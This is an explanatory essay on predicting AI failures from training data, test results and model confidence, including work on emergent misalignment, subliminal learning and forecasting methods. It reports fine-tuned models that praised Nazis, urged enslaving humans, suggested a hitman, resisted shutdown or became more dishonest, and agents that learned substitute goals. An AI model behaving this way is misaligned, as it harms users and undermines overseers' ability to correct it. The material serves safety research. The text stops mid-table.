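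Langosco and colleagues found that running right was consistent across the seeds they tried, but another of their results depends partly on the seed. They trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which looks like a preference for colour over shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) investigated this in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* by training over 1,000 agents in simpler mazes.

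A digital image stores each colour as separate amounts of red, green and blue, and yellow is red and green together. The agents could therefore find the yellow line by looking for red, for green, or for both. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a green line, some agents preferred the gem and others the line, although they differed only in their random seeds. Given a choice between a red line and a green line on a black background, the agents split roughly evenly. A person looking at the training images would see a yellow line and probably wouldn't think to ask whether the agent would treat it as red or green.

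Some results were very rare. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to find a white line, and exactly one was highly capable but strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A developer who trained ten agents would have about a 2% chance of seeing one like it.

### Failures on familiar inputs

Some failures have little to do with missing examples. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. In ten attempts it answered 2 or 3, and other chatbots gave answers as high as 7. The exact question may well be rare in web text, but the answer, unlike a stranger's birthday, follows from the word's spelling.

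Kalai and colleagues distinguish errors that occur because the data contains no pattern from errors that occur because the model is poorly suited to the pattern. They compare the second kind to using a straight line to separate the points inside a circle from those outside it, which fails no matter how many points are added. Language models have similar trouble counting letters because they receive text in chunks that often contain several letters. A model that first writes the word out one letter at a time can avoid much of this trouble without new training data.

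Shortcuts are features that help a system get the right answer in training but are unreliable in use. D'Amour and colleagues describe a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious patches of skin. The marks helped to predict cancer in the training photographs, so the problem is structural, and more photographs of the same kind would only strengthen this reliance. An engineer who noticed the ink could have predicted trouble with unmarked skin for any copy of the network. A search for rare cases could easily have missed this misleading pattern, because it appeared in plentiful data.

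How much a system relies on a shortcut can still depend on the random seed. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to score how similar two sentences are. They measured how much the score for "a doctor is walking" differed when it was paired with "a woman is walking" rather than "a man is walking", and did the same for other jobs. The correlation between this difference and the share of women in each job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the fine-tuned models, although they all did about equally well on the ordinary test.

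Adversarial examples are inputs that a system would handle correctly if someone hadn't altered them slightly to make it fail. The change may be too small for a person to notice. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simple kind of network mathematically and showed that a small, carefully chosen shift in the inputs could roughly triple one network's error. The same shift barely affected another network with the same training data but different random weights. The harmful shift depended on those weights, so an engineer couldn't have found it from the training data alone.

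### Different answers from one model

A single trained model can also give different answers to the same question. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated the systematic part of a model's errors from the random part using a standard formula:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. The formula distinguishes the two kinds of model compared earlier, one with a 70% chance of being right on every question and one that is always right on 70% of questions and always wrong on the rest. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, both have an error of 0.30. The first model's error is 0.09 bias² and 0.21 variance, and the second's is all bias². Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence",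 which is 70% for the first model and zero for the second.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3 on science questions, software repair and other tasks, generally with at least 30 attempts at each question. The questions on which a model reasoned longest had the most random errors. Those questions may have been harder, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts had a substantially higher share of random error than the shorter ones, but similar accuracy.

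Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. A smaller share of their errors was random on easy questions, but on the hardest questions the random share stayed the same or rose, though that trend was noisy. Newer models have since replaced all of these and may behave differently. In the multiple-choice tests, the researchers also changed the example questions shown to the model between attempts, so some of the variation in its answers came from the input.

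Random errors limit how well anyone can predict a single attempt, but they are often easier to correct than systematic ones. If a model has a 70% chance of being right each time, the majority of 11 independent answers will be right about 92% of the time. Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to science questions and found that variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers, while bias didn't change. Combining repeated attempts doesn't work for many real tasks, because an agent can't always undo an action such as deleting a file.

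Consistent answers aren't necessarily right, either. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) gave coding models task descriptions too vague to settle what the program should do. For a large fraction of the tasks, the models chose the same interpretation every time, even over 25 attempts. Comparing those attempts would not have shown a user that the description was ambiguous. The instructions were underspecified here, rather than the training data, but the models again settled on one of several possible readings.

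### Knowing how the system learns

A defender of the four-step argument could reply that a sensible engineer would consider not only the data but also how the network is built, what its training rewards, and which patterns such networks tend to learn first. In the braking example, an engineer who knows the data and the starting weights can predict exactly what the system will do. Developers could also remove chance by starting both weights at zero. Both weights would then end at 0.5, and the system would brake for a person or for flashing lights.

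There is good evidence for this reply. McCoy and his co-authors tested GPT-4 on ciphers to check predictions they had derived mainly from the next-word objective. The sentence pairs used to test BERT targeted habits that researchers already expected it to learn, and on average the copies did show those habits. Langosco and colleagues explain that agents tend to learn a substitute goal when it is simpler than the intended one or gives more frequent feedback. In CoinRun, running right seems easier to learn than recognising a coin, and their agents learned to run right with every seed.

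However, people often learn about these tendencies by training similar systems and seeing how they fail. Researchers needed over 1,000 agents to trace an apparent preference for colour over shape to the way images store colour. Even then, the colour channels explained only a little over half of the variation between agents in one of the tests. Langosco and colleagues expected agents to favour simple substitutes, but were surprised by how long the agents kept using location in the maze.

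The reply therefore works best for average failure rates and for habits strong enough to appear in every copy. It works much less well when two rules are about equally easy to learn, as red and green were in the mazes. An engineer can then predict that copies will differ, and perhaps how often each rule will appear, but not which rule a particular copy has learned.

A company usually releases only one trained model, though, so it doesn't need to predict what every possible copy would do. If its engineers have noticed that the warning lights always flashed when somebody crossed in the training data, they can test whether the finished system brakes for a person where there are no lights. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing explicitly for any behaviour that the standard test doesn't guarantee. Someone must first notice the coincidence in the data, and it is much easier to notice that a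 coin is always on the right than that yellow contains both red and green.

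## Fine-tuning data and unexpected behaviour

Some fine-tuning sets have changed models in ways that surprised the researchers who made the sets, even though a model's failures should be easiest to predict from this kind of training data, if anyone can predict them from data alone. Nobody can read all the text that a large language model learns from in pretraining, but fine-tuning sets are much smaller, often a few thousand examples, so one person could read a whole set in a few days.

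### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025, researchers reported that training a model to write insecure code had also changed its behaviour outside coding. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) give a fuller account in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the reply didn't mention. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code in over 80% of similar tasks that it hadn't seen. But it also gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code. It asserted that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology, and suggested a hitman to a user who was fed up with their husband.

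The researchers put a selected set of questions to the model and had another model judge how harmful each answer was. They counted 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers as misaligned, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's. The figure was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. They named this effect emergent misalignment and warned that answers to such questions may not show how much harm a model would do in practice.

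Control experiments by Betley and colleagues narrow down the cause. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in each example had asked for it, for instance for educational purposes. Flawed code is therefore not enough by itself. Models given "jailbreak" training, which teaches a model to comply with harmful requests, complied with them but did not show the same broad change. The researchers suspect that the intention the examples suggest makes the difference, since someone who slips security flaws into code for an unsuspecting user probably means harm.

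Betley and colleagues write that this result surprised even researchers in the field. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* mentions a preregistered survey in which experts failed to predict it.

The effect also depends on details that a reader might overlook. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote harmful advice as code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same. Models trained on the code versions became misaligned 52.5% less often on average. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost immediately, but this was largely because the good and bad examples had replies of different lengths. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid correction disappeared.

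*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that models with similar misalignment rates can differ markedly in which behaviours changed, so even someone who forecast the rate correctly would not know from it what kind of failure to expect.

### Why gaps don't explain it

Gaps in the training data can't account for these results. The secure and insecure code sets had the same gaps, since neither contained marriage advice or opinions about AI, but only the insecure set made GPT-4o misaligned. GPT-4o's earlier training had also covered such questions, because it answered them acceptably before fine-tuning.

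The trouble arose because all 6,000 examples fitted both "write insecure code" and "harm the user", just as two braking rules fitted the same recordings of pedestrian crossings. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy* found that models can learn the narrow rule but that the general one is more stable and efficient, which may be why models tend to learn it.

The model also behaves worst on inputs that most resemble its fine-tuning examples, whereas if gaps were the cause, it should behave worst on those that resemble them least. Betley and colleagues got more misaligned answers when they asked for replies in the form of Python code. Li and colleagues collected 822 user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in an evil way. Before fine-tuning, they measured each prompt's distance from the average training prompt using the model's activations, the numbers that a network computes internally as it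 processes text. After fine-tuning, the model gave more evil answers to closer prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness across twelve combinations of model and harmful training set.

That correlation makes the relationship look somewhat stronger than it is. Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time, which removes much of the noise, and they reported the result from each network's best-performing layer, though many other layers showed the same pattern.

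Adding ordinary examples to the training data may prevent misalignment. Betley and colleagues cite a study in which misalignment emerged only when insecure examples made up at least 75% of a mixed training set. Adding ordinary examples resembles filling a gap in the data, but a developer could do it without any idea which failure to expect.

### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model that it loved an animal, such as cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They threw away every reply that contained anything except properly formatted numbers, and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. Although the fine-tuning data didn't mention cats, the student became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal. The effect appeared only when the teacher and student had the same base model.

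A person could read every line of that training set and find only numbers. One hypothesis is that, in a particular network, making certain numbers more likely also makes the word "cat" more likely, because the network uses some of the same internal machinery for both. A network with a different history would have different links. If this is right, only a student model with the right links would pick up the trait from the data, and a person couldn't find the trait by reading the data without the model.

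Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect is fragile. LoRA fine-tunes a model with less computation by leaving the original network unchanged and training a small set of added numbers. Its "rank" limits how complicated the change can be. In the open models they tested, the trait passed on best at middling ranks and not at all when they fine-tuned the whole network. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so they couldn't check whether the same is true of Cloud's results with GPT models.

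Opening instructions also affected whether a student showed its teacher's preference. Nief and colleagues trained one student on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, under a standard instruction that began "You are ChatGPT". At one LoRA rank, the student's replies mentioned wolves 97.9% of the time when it received the same instruction again. With no instruction the figure was 13.0%, not far above the 8.9% for the model without fine-tuning. This makes subliminal learning less alarming in practice but no easier to predict, because a forecaster would need to know the base model, the fine-tuning method and the wording of an instruction, as well as the data.

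### How well people and chatbots read training data

Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) tested readers directly in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. They used automatic search to produce 6,575 small training sets that each look fairly ordinary but change a model's behaviour in one of eight chosen ways. One set consists of everyday questions and answers, and a model trained on it apologises repeatedly when criticised.

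Ye and colleagues then showed 64 of these sets to people who work in machine learning. Each person could read all of the roughly 150 examples in a set before choosing one of the eight behaviours. The 21 participants who passed an attention check were right in 63% of 168 attempts. Random guessing would have scored 50%, because many sets changed several behaviours and any of these counted as correct. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86%.

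Both scores are less impressive than they seem. About 67% of the sets made the model more likely to resist being shut down, so giving that answer every time would have scored about 67%, slightly more than the experts. GPT-5.6 Sol often gave that answer when it missed the intended behaviour. If only the intended behaviour counts, the experts were right 21% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 57%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. So GPT-5.6 Sol could detect something in the data that most of the experts couldn't.

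The test was deliberately hard because the search favoured training sets whose effects automatic readers failed to guess, so the scores don't measure how predictable ordinary data is. It was also easier than a developer's task in one respect, because it supplied a list of eight possible effects to choose from. Such effects also occur outside the laboratory. Ye and colleagues cite Anthropic's discovery, made only after release, that a set of business-skills data used in training Claude Opus 4.7 had made the model more dishonest.

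Most of the effects did not depend on one particular model. Ye and colleagues searched for them using a small Qwen model, then trained five other models on the same data, two of them from the Llama family. In 72% of cases the effect appeared in all five. This is encouraging for predicting behaviour from data, and unlike subliminal learning. But the share fell to 53% for the datasets about which all three automatic readers had answered incorrectly in the multiple-choice test, so the effects that are hardest to read from the data are also more likely to depend on the model. Some effects also did not reappear when the researchers trained the same model on the same data again.

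### Persona vectors and other uses of the model's activations

A developer who has the model as well as the data can look at how the model processes each example. Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and four co-authors introduced in 2025, are one way to do this. The developer runs the model with an instruction to be evil, runs it again with an instruction to be kind, and averages the activations in each case. The persona vector is the difference:

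v = (average activations when evil) − (average activations when kind)

Adding the direction v to the model's activations while it runs makes its answers more evil, and subtracting it makes them less so. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that such directions form early in pretraining and can still steer the model after post-training. A developer can therefore compute such a direction before fine-tuning starts.

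To screen a training example, the developer records the model's activations a as it processes the example and calculates their projection onto the vector v. This projection, a·v/|v|, measures how far a points in the direction of v. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If v = (3, 4), its length |v| is 5. A training reply with activations (2, 1) has a projection of (2×3 + 1×4)/5 = 2. If the model's own reply to the same prompt has activations (1, 0), its projection is 0.6. The training reply is 1.4 further along the evil direction, so training on it would probably push the model that way. The developer can average these differences over the whole training set to judge whether the set is likely to cause such a shift.

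The method needs a vector for every trait, so it can't flag a trait nobody has thought of. It may also miss some of the traits it targets. Li and colleagues dispute that emergent misalignment is a switch to an evil persona. After fine-tuning, models gave more evil answers to prompts that were close to the harmful training data, but models that were simply instructed to be evil did not show this pattern. They also tested a related method that takes its direction from an already misaligned model. The directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated), while those from bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned.

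*From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the training data without naming a trait. The researchers average a model's activations over the training set, add a multiple of that average to the model's activations before fine-tuning, and ask it questions. They tested this on harmless-looking sets that gave a model new favourites. A keyword search and a GPT-4o reader found nothing in these sets. The results below give the share of Qwen3-14B's answers that named each favourite.

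| Favourite | Before fine-tuning | Predicted | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The predictions for pandas and the United Kingdom are close, but the one for Reagan is far too low and the one for New York is in the wrong direction. The method got the direction right in three of the four cases, the same as guessing that every figure would rise. Wang and colleagues also tried a range of multiples and reported the best result, and a developer who doesn't yet know the outcome may have no way to choose the right multiple. The method picks up something that the two readers missed, but these figures don't show that it can predict how large a change will be.

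Li and colleagues' distance measure has more evidence behind it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise found, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, that a model's activations before fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores on particular prompts afterwards. These methods mainly predict on which prompts a harmful training set will worsen a model's behaviour. They are less useful to a developer who doesn't know whether a training set is harmful.

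### Learning from earlier fine-tuning runs

Another approach is to fine-tune many models, record the results, and look for patterns. This predicts ordinary performance fairly well. Luo, Long and colleagues (2026), in *TuneAhead*, used over 1,300 fine-tuning runs of one model to predict how well further runs would turn out. Their predictor uses a description of the data and measurements of the model's early learning from a short trial run.

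In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied prediction from training data to misbehaviour. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 training sets and used multiple-choice questions to measure 16 kinds of failure, such as flattery and deception. A forecaster had to estimate the probability that fine-tuning a given model on a given training set would make a given failure clearly more common. The test used the five strongest models, with training sets that the forecaster had not learned from.

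The main measure was AUROC, the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a random case where the failure appeared than to a random case where it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5. Leading chatbots that read 100 training examples scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Models that forecast their own behaviour scored 0.448, a little worse than guessing.

The researchers did much better with a combination of four numbers:

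- how often this kind of failure had appeared in earlier fine-tuning runs
- how consistently the data pushes a model towards this failure, according to a chatbot that has searched the training set
- how strongly the data pushes towards any of the 16 failures, by the same chatbot's ratings
- how often the model already chose the bad answer before fine-tuning

A simple statistical formula, fitted to the earlier runs, turned these four numbers into a probability and scored 0.801. When GPT-5.6 Sol received only the numbers, it ranked cases almost as well (0.785), but its probabilities were much less accurate. Most of the improvement therefore came from the numbers themselves, and the formula mainly made the probabilities more accurate.

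An AUROC of 0.80 is useful but leaves many errors. In a test with equal numbers of failures and non-failures, the forecaster was right 69.7% of the time. Failures appeared in about 22% of the original cases. If the forecaster is equally accurate on both groups, then out of 1,000 such cases it would give about 389 warnings, of which about 153 would be correct. Of the 611 cases it passed as safe, about 67 would still fail. That is a failure rate of 11%, half the 22% expected without a forecast.

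Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to remove suspicious examples from real training data. Models trained on the filtered data usually did better on multiple-choice questions, but in simulated conversations the benefit was too small to distinguish from chance.

### Tracing behaviour back to its examples

Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to something a model does. Influence functions are an older and cheaper method than MAGIC, mentioned earlier, and use only the finished model. They estimate what would happen to a behaviour if one training example counted slightly more:

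influence of example m = −∇φ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓₘ

The symbols have the following meanings:

- φ is a number that measures the behaviour, and ∇φ is how it changes with each of the model's parameters.
- ℓₘ is the model's error on example m, and ∇ℓₘ is how that error changes with each parameter.
- H describes how sharply the total error curves around the trained model. If it curves steeply, the other examples hold the parameters in place and one example can't move them far.

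Suppose a model is a single number fitted to ten measurements by least squares, which gives their average, 5. One measurement is 15. φ is the model itself, so ∇φ is 1. With half the squared difference as the error, ∇ℓₘ is 5 − 15 = −10 and H is 10. The influence is −1 × (1/10) × (−10) = 1, so removing that measurement should lower the average by about 1, to 4. The true average of the other nine is 3.89. The estimate is slightly off because the formula is an approximation for small changes. For a network with billions of parameters, H is too large to calculate in full, so researchers have to approximate it.

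In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) used this method to study emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned a model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, and about 45% of its answers to general questions were then misaligned. They then removed a fifth of the examples and trained again. Removing a random fifth made hardly any difference. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%.

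They also ranked the examples with WildGuard, a program that detects harmful text. Removing the 20% that WildGuard rated most harmful had no significant effect. The comparison was not entirely fair, because WildGuard is designed to separate harmful text from harmless text, not to rank thousands of harmful examples. Still, the result suggests that the examples that look worst to a reader aren't necessarily the ones that do the most damage.

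Attribution of this kind does not predict a failure, because it needs examples of the failure first. Paulo and colleagues calculated ∇φ from answers that the misaligned model had already given. An engineer with a new training set has no such answers and may not know which behaviour φ should represent.

A developer could still fine-tune one model, find the most influential examples and remove them before training another. Paulo and colleagues found that influence scores from one model were somewhat useful for others but worked best on the model that produced them. Across models, the scores marked broadly the same examples as harmful but differed on which mattered most.

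### Reading the data or using the model

People are bad at predicting a model's behaviour from its training data alone, at least when the training sets are chosen to be difficult. Chatbots do better, but results differ on how much better. In Ye and colleagues' test, GPT-5.6 Sol could often pick the right behaviour from a list, but in Chen and colleagues' test it was no better than chance at judging whether a given failure would appear. Every training set in the first test had some effect, while most cases in the second had none, and it is easier to predict what effect a training set would have than whether it will have one.

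The most successful forecasting method so far combines a chatbot's reading of the fine-tuning data with a record of how earlier models turned out. Surprisingly, information about the model being fine-tuned added little. The method's formula relied almost entirely on the chatbot's rating of how strongly the data pushes towards misbehaviour in general. The model's own answers before fine-tuning, used alone, gave an AUROC of 0.410, where 0.5 is chance. Work by Li and colleagues suggests that a model's activations may hold more information than its answers, but Chen and colleagues couldn't test this on the commercial models in their study because outsiders can't see those models' activations.

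Subliminal learning is the clearest case in which a reader needs the model as well as the data, because the data alone does not show what the model will learn from it. For emergent misalignment, reading the data may be enough once someone knows what to look for. A chatbot in 2026 can recognise insecure code as a warning sign partly because Betley and colleagues published what training on it did to GPT-4o. The forecaster that learned from earlier runs also depends on knowing what to look for, since it covers only the 16 kinds of failure that its makers chose to measure. Chen and colleagues leave predicting unlisted failures to future work.

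## Forecasting failures from tests, new inputs and the system's own confidence

Most people who use a chatbot can't see its training data, and even its developers can't read all of it. Both groups can still try to forecast the chatbot's failures from its test results, the inputs it receives in use, or signs of how confident it is. These methods don't need the training data because they assume something about how new inputs resemble earlier ones. That assumption is usually hard to check in advance.

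### Accuracy before and after a shift

Developers may know an image classifier's accuracy on held-out photographs from the training distribution and want to predict its accuracy on photographs from another source. Older theory bounds the change in accuracy by the distance between the two distributions, but unless that distance is small, the bound allows almost any accuracy on the new photographs.

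Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found a much more regular pattern. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and compared each model's accuracy before and after a shift. For many shifts the results fell close to a line:

Φ⁻¹(accuracy after) ≈ a + b × Φ⁻¹(accuracy before)

The function Φ⁻¹, called the probit, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The constants a and b depend on the shift. For example, if a is −0.5 and b is 1, a model with 90% accuracy before the shift should have about 78% after it, and a model with 95% should have about 87%.

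The fit was often very close. For 219 models trained on ImageNet and tested on a newly collected version of its test set, the line explained 99.6% of the variation. For 162 models that classified satellite images from later years, it explained 98.4%. Models trained for longer or on more data from the same source moved along the line but stayed on it.

Accuracy on familiar images did not always predict accuracy on new ones. Miller and colleagues trained models to find tumours in images of breast tissue, then tested them on images from a hospital not included in the training data. Models that were right on 95% of the familiar images scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new ones. The linear relationship also broke down for some artificial distortions, such as random noise added to small photographs. For wildlife photographs taken by automatic cameras at new sites, it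 explained only 54% of the variation among models trained from scratch.

Models that are more accurate than others before a shift can even be less accurate than them after it. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that wrongly labelled training data, together with features that are irrelevant to the task, can be enough to cause this reversal.

Fitting the line requires correct answers for images from after the shift. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) avoids this by measuring how often two networks give the same answer, which doesn't require knowing the right one. Where accuracy follows a line, agreement between pairs of networks tends to follow nearly the same line, so developers can fit the line to agreement and use it to predict accuracy. But they still need to know that accuracy follows a line for the shift in question, and the method predicts only the failure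 rate, not which images the classifier will get wrong.

### Estimating accuracy without the right answers

Another method uses the classifier's confidence, meaning the probability it gives its chosen answer. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) start with familiar images whose correct answers are known. If the classifier is right on 90% of them, they find the confidence level that it exceeds on 90% of them. If it exceeds that level on only 75% of the new images, they predict an accuracy of 75%. In their tests on image classifiers, these predictions were two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods.

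The same paper proves that no method of this kind can work for every shift. An example with invented numbers shows why. A hospital uses a program that diagnoses a disease whenever a scan contains a shadow. Half the patients there have the disease. Shadows appear in 90% of the ill patients' scans and 30% of the healthy patients', so the program is right 80% of the time. A second hospital starts using the program, and 360 of its first 1,000 scans contain shadows, but nobody there knows yet which patients are ill.

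In the first case, a shadow means the same at the second hospital as at the first, where 75% of patients with a shadow were ill and 87.5% of those without one were healthy. At the second hospital, the program would then be right about 270 of the 360 patients with shadows and 560 of the other 640, so its accuracy would be 83%.

In the second case, the disease looks the same as before but is rarer, and only 100 of the 1,000 patients have it. Shadows appear in the scans of 90 ill patients and 270 healthy ones, which again makes 360. The program is now right about the 90 ill patients with shadows and the 630 healthy patients without them, so its accuracy is 72%.

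Statisticians call the first case covariate shift and the second label shift. The scans are the same in both, so any method that uses only the scans must give the same accuracy estimate, which must be wrong in at least one case. Accuracy is higher than at the first hospital in one case and lower in the other, so the staff can't tell from the scans whether it rose or fell.

In the notation used earlier, the first hospital provides p(x, y) and the new scans provide q(x). Garg and colleagues prove that these determine any classifier's accuracy only if a further assumption fixes q(y | x), the chance that each answer is correct given the input. Estimating accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best possible classifier. Someone who could calculate any classifier's accuracy could find the right answer for one kind of scan by changing the classifier's answer and checking whether accuracy rose.

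This result means that success on past shifts doesn't guarantee success on the next one, though the methods can still be useful because real shifts may fit their assumptions. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of many such methods, found that they failed when the shift changed the mix of groups in the data and the groups were strongly tied to a misleading feature. For groups defined without such a feature, five of the methods ranked accuracies fairly well, with average correlations between 0.64 and 0.79. So the methods can fail when a classifier has learned a shortcut, such as the ink marks around suspicious patches of skin.

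### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Developers could use out-of-distribution detection, which flags unfamiliar inputs for a person to deal with, instead of estimating accuracy. A common detector flags any input on which the classifier's confidence is low. Others measure an input's distance from the training data, as Schmidt and colleagues did for driving scenes.

Developers have examples of familiar inputs but can't collect examples of everything else. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) asked when a detector of unfamiliar inputs can be learned, meaning that enough examples would very probably produce a nearly optimal one. They found a condition that must hold for this and proved that in several settings no algorithm can succeed. In the extreme case where some unfamiliar inputs look exactly like familiar ones, no detector can separate them, and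 a detector trained only on familiar inputs can't learn that they overlap.

Fang and colleagues add that some of the conditions behind their negative results may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, turn several negative results into positive ones by using a weaker standard of learnability. Roughly, this standard lets the number of examples needed vary from case to case, instead of requiring a single number that is enough in every permitted case. This is an improvement, but a developer who doesn't know which case applies may not know whether they have collected enough examples.

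A detector that recognised every unfamiliar input would still not predict failures perfectly. It would give some unnecessary warnings, because learned systems handle many unfamiliar inputs correctly, and it could miss failures on inputs that look ordinary. In the altered CoinRun levels, for instance, the coin, the wall and the obstacles looked as they had in training, and only the coin's position was new. A detector that compared the general appearance of the screen with the training levels could easily have found nothing unusual, and there was nothing to lower the agent's confidence as it ran past the coin.

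### Monitoring disagreement between models

The second hospital needs an alarm that sounds when accuracy falls but not when the patients change harmlessly. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) designed a method for this, called D3M, in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*. One of their tests used a program that predicts whether a hospital patient will die within 14 days, where checking the predictions against the right answers means waiting to see which patients die.

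D3M depends on having many slightly different versions of the same model. Training a large network many times would be expensive, so Nguyen and colleagues train it once but make its last layer probabilistic. Sampling from that layer gives many variants cheaply. The method then works as follows:

1. Take a random sample of m familiar inputs and record the main model's answer to each.
2. Draw K variants and count how often each variant's answers differ from the main model's. Keep the highest rate of disagreement, φ.
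3. Repeat this with many samples of familiar inputs to find out how large φ normally is.
4. In use, collect m new inputs, calculate φ in the same way, and raise an alarm if it is unusually high.

For a batch of m inputs, φ = max over k of (1/m) Σᵢ 1[ŷᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ ≠ ȳᵢ], where ȳᵢ is the main model's answer to input i, ŷᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ is variant k's answer, and the bracket equals 1 when they differ and 0 otherwise. Suppose φ was above 12% for only one in 20 batches of familiar inputs. If 12% is the alarm threshold, a new batch with a φ of 18% would raise an alarm. About 5% of batches should raise false alarms if nothing has changed.

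D3M assumes that variants of a model which agree on familiar inputs will disagree where the training data didn't determine the answer. Nguyen and colleagues report that it raised few false alarms when a shift was harmless and detected harmful shifts at rates competitive with existing methods. Unlike most of those methods, it doesn't need the training data once the model is in use, which helps when the data is patients' records.

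D3M's mathematical guarantees require assumptions about the shift, as Garg's proof implies they must. In the example of the two cases, D3M would receive the same scans in both, so it would have no basis for raising an alarm only in the second. Comparing variants also can't reveal an error they all make. None of the 100 copies of BERT scored above 4% on questions about passives, so comparing them would have shown mostly agreement on wrong answers. D3M's variants are more alike than those copies, because they share everything except the last layer. Nguyen and colleagues found that the variants mostly agreed with the main model, so they added randomness to make the variants' answers more diverse.

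### Predicting success on single questions

Researchers can use a chatbot's test record to predict whether it will answer a particular question correctly. They train a second, usually much smaller program, called an assessor, on earlier questions and whether the chatbot answered them correctly. The assessor then estimates the chatbot's chance of success on a new question before the chatbot receives it. People seem to be poor at this task. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) reports that players did only slightly better than guessing in a game that asked them to predict whether GPT-4 would answer questions correctly.

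PredictaBoard tests pairs of language models and assessors. It measures the share of questions a pair can accept while keeping the error rate within a chosen limit, which is a practical version of the validity envelope. For example, an assessor might rank 1,000 questions by the model's predicted chance of success. If the model gets 10% of the top 300 wrong, and accepting any more questions would push the error rate above 10%, the pair can accept 30% of the questions at a 10% limit.

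Pacchiardi and colleagues paired each of 41 language models with 12 simple assessors, which predicted whether the model would answer a question correctly using only a numerical summary of the question's text. The assessors were trained on part of MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, and most did about as well as guessing on the rest. The best had an AUROC of about 0.7, where guessing scores 0.5. Good pairs could accept many questions when the limit on errors was 20%, but far fewer at 10% and almost none below 5%. Results were worse on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. The pairs that did best there weren't the best on MMLU-Pro, so a developer couldn't have chosen the right assessor from its results on familiar questions.

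A more successful approach describes what each question demands. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces 18 scales for demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of social science and understanding other people's beliefs. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more, with descriptions and examples for every level. A language model rated 16,108 questions from 20 existing tests on these scales.

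A system's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds about half the time. If a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, the system will probably fail because its second ability is too low. The comparison gives a reason for the forecast as well as a probability. To make their forecasts, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate assessor for each of 15 language models. Each assessor's inputs were the question's demands on 18 scales and a number for how hard the answer was to guess.

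One scale rates how unusual a question is, because a model may have memorised common questions. This rating is a rough substitute for counting similar examples in the training data, which is secret. It is only one of the 19 numbers the method uses to forecast failure.

Zhou and colleagues compared their assessor with one that used a numerical summary of the question's words and one made by fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The figures below are averages over the 15 models, weighted towards the more accurate ones.

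| Questions | Demand scales | Summary of words | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
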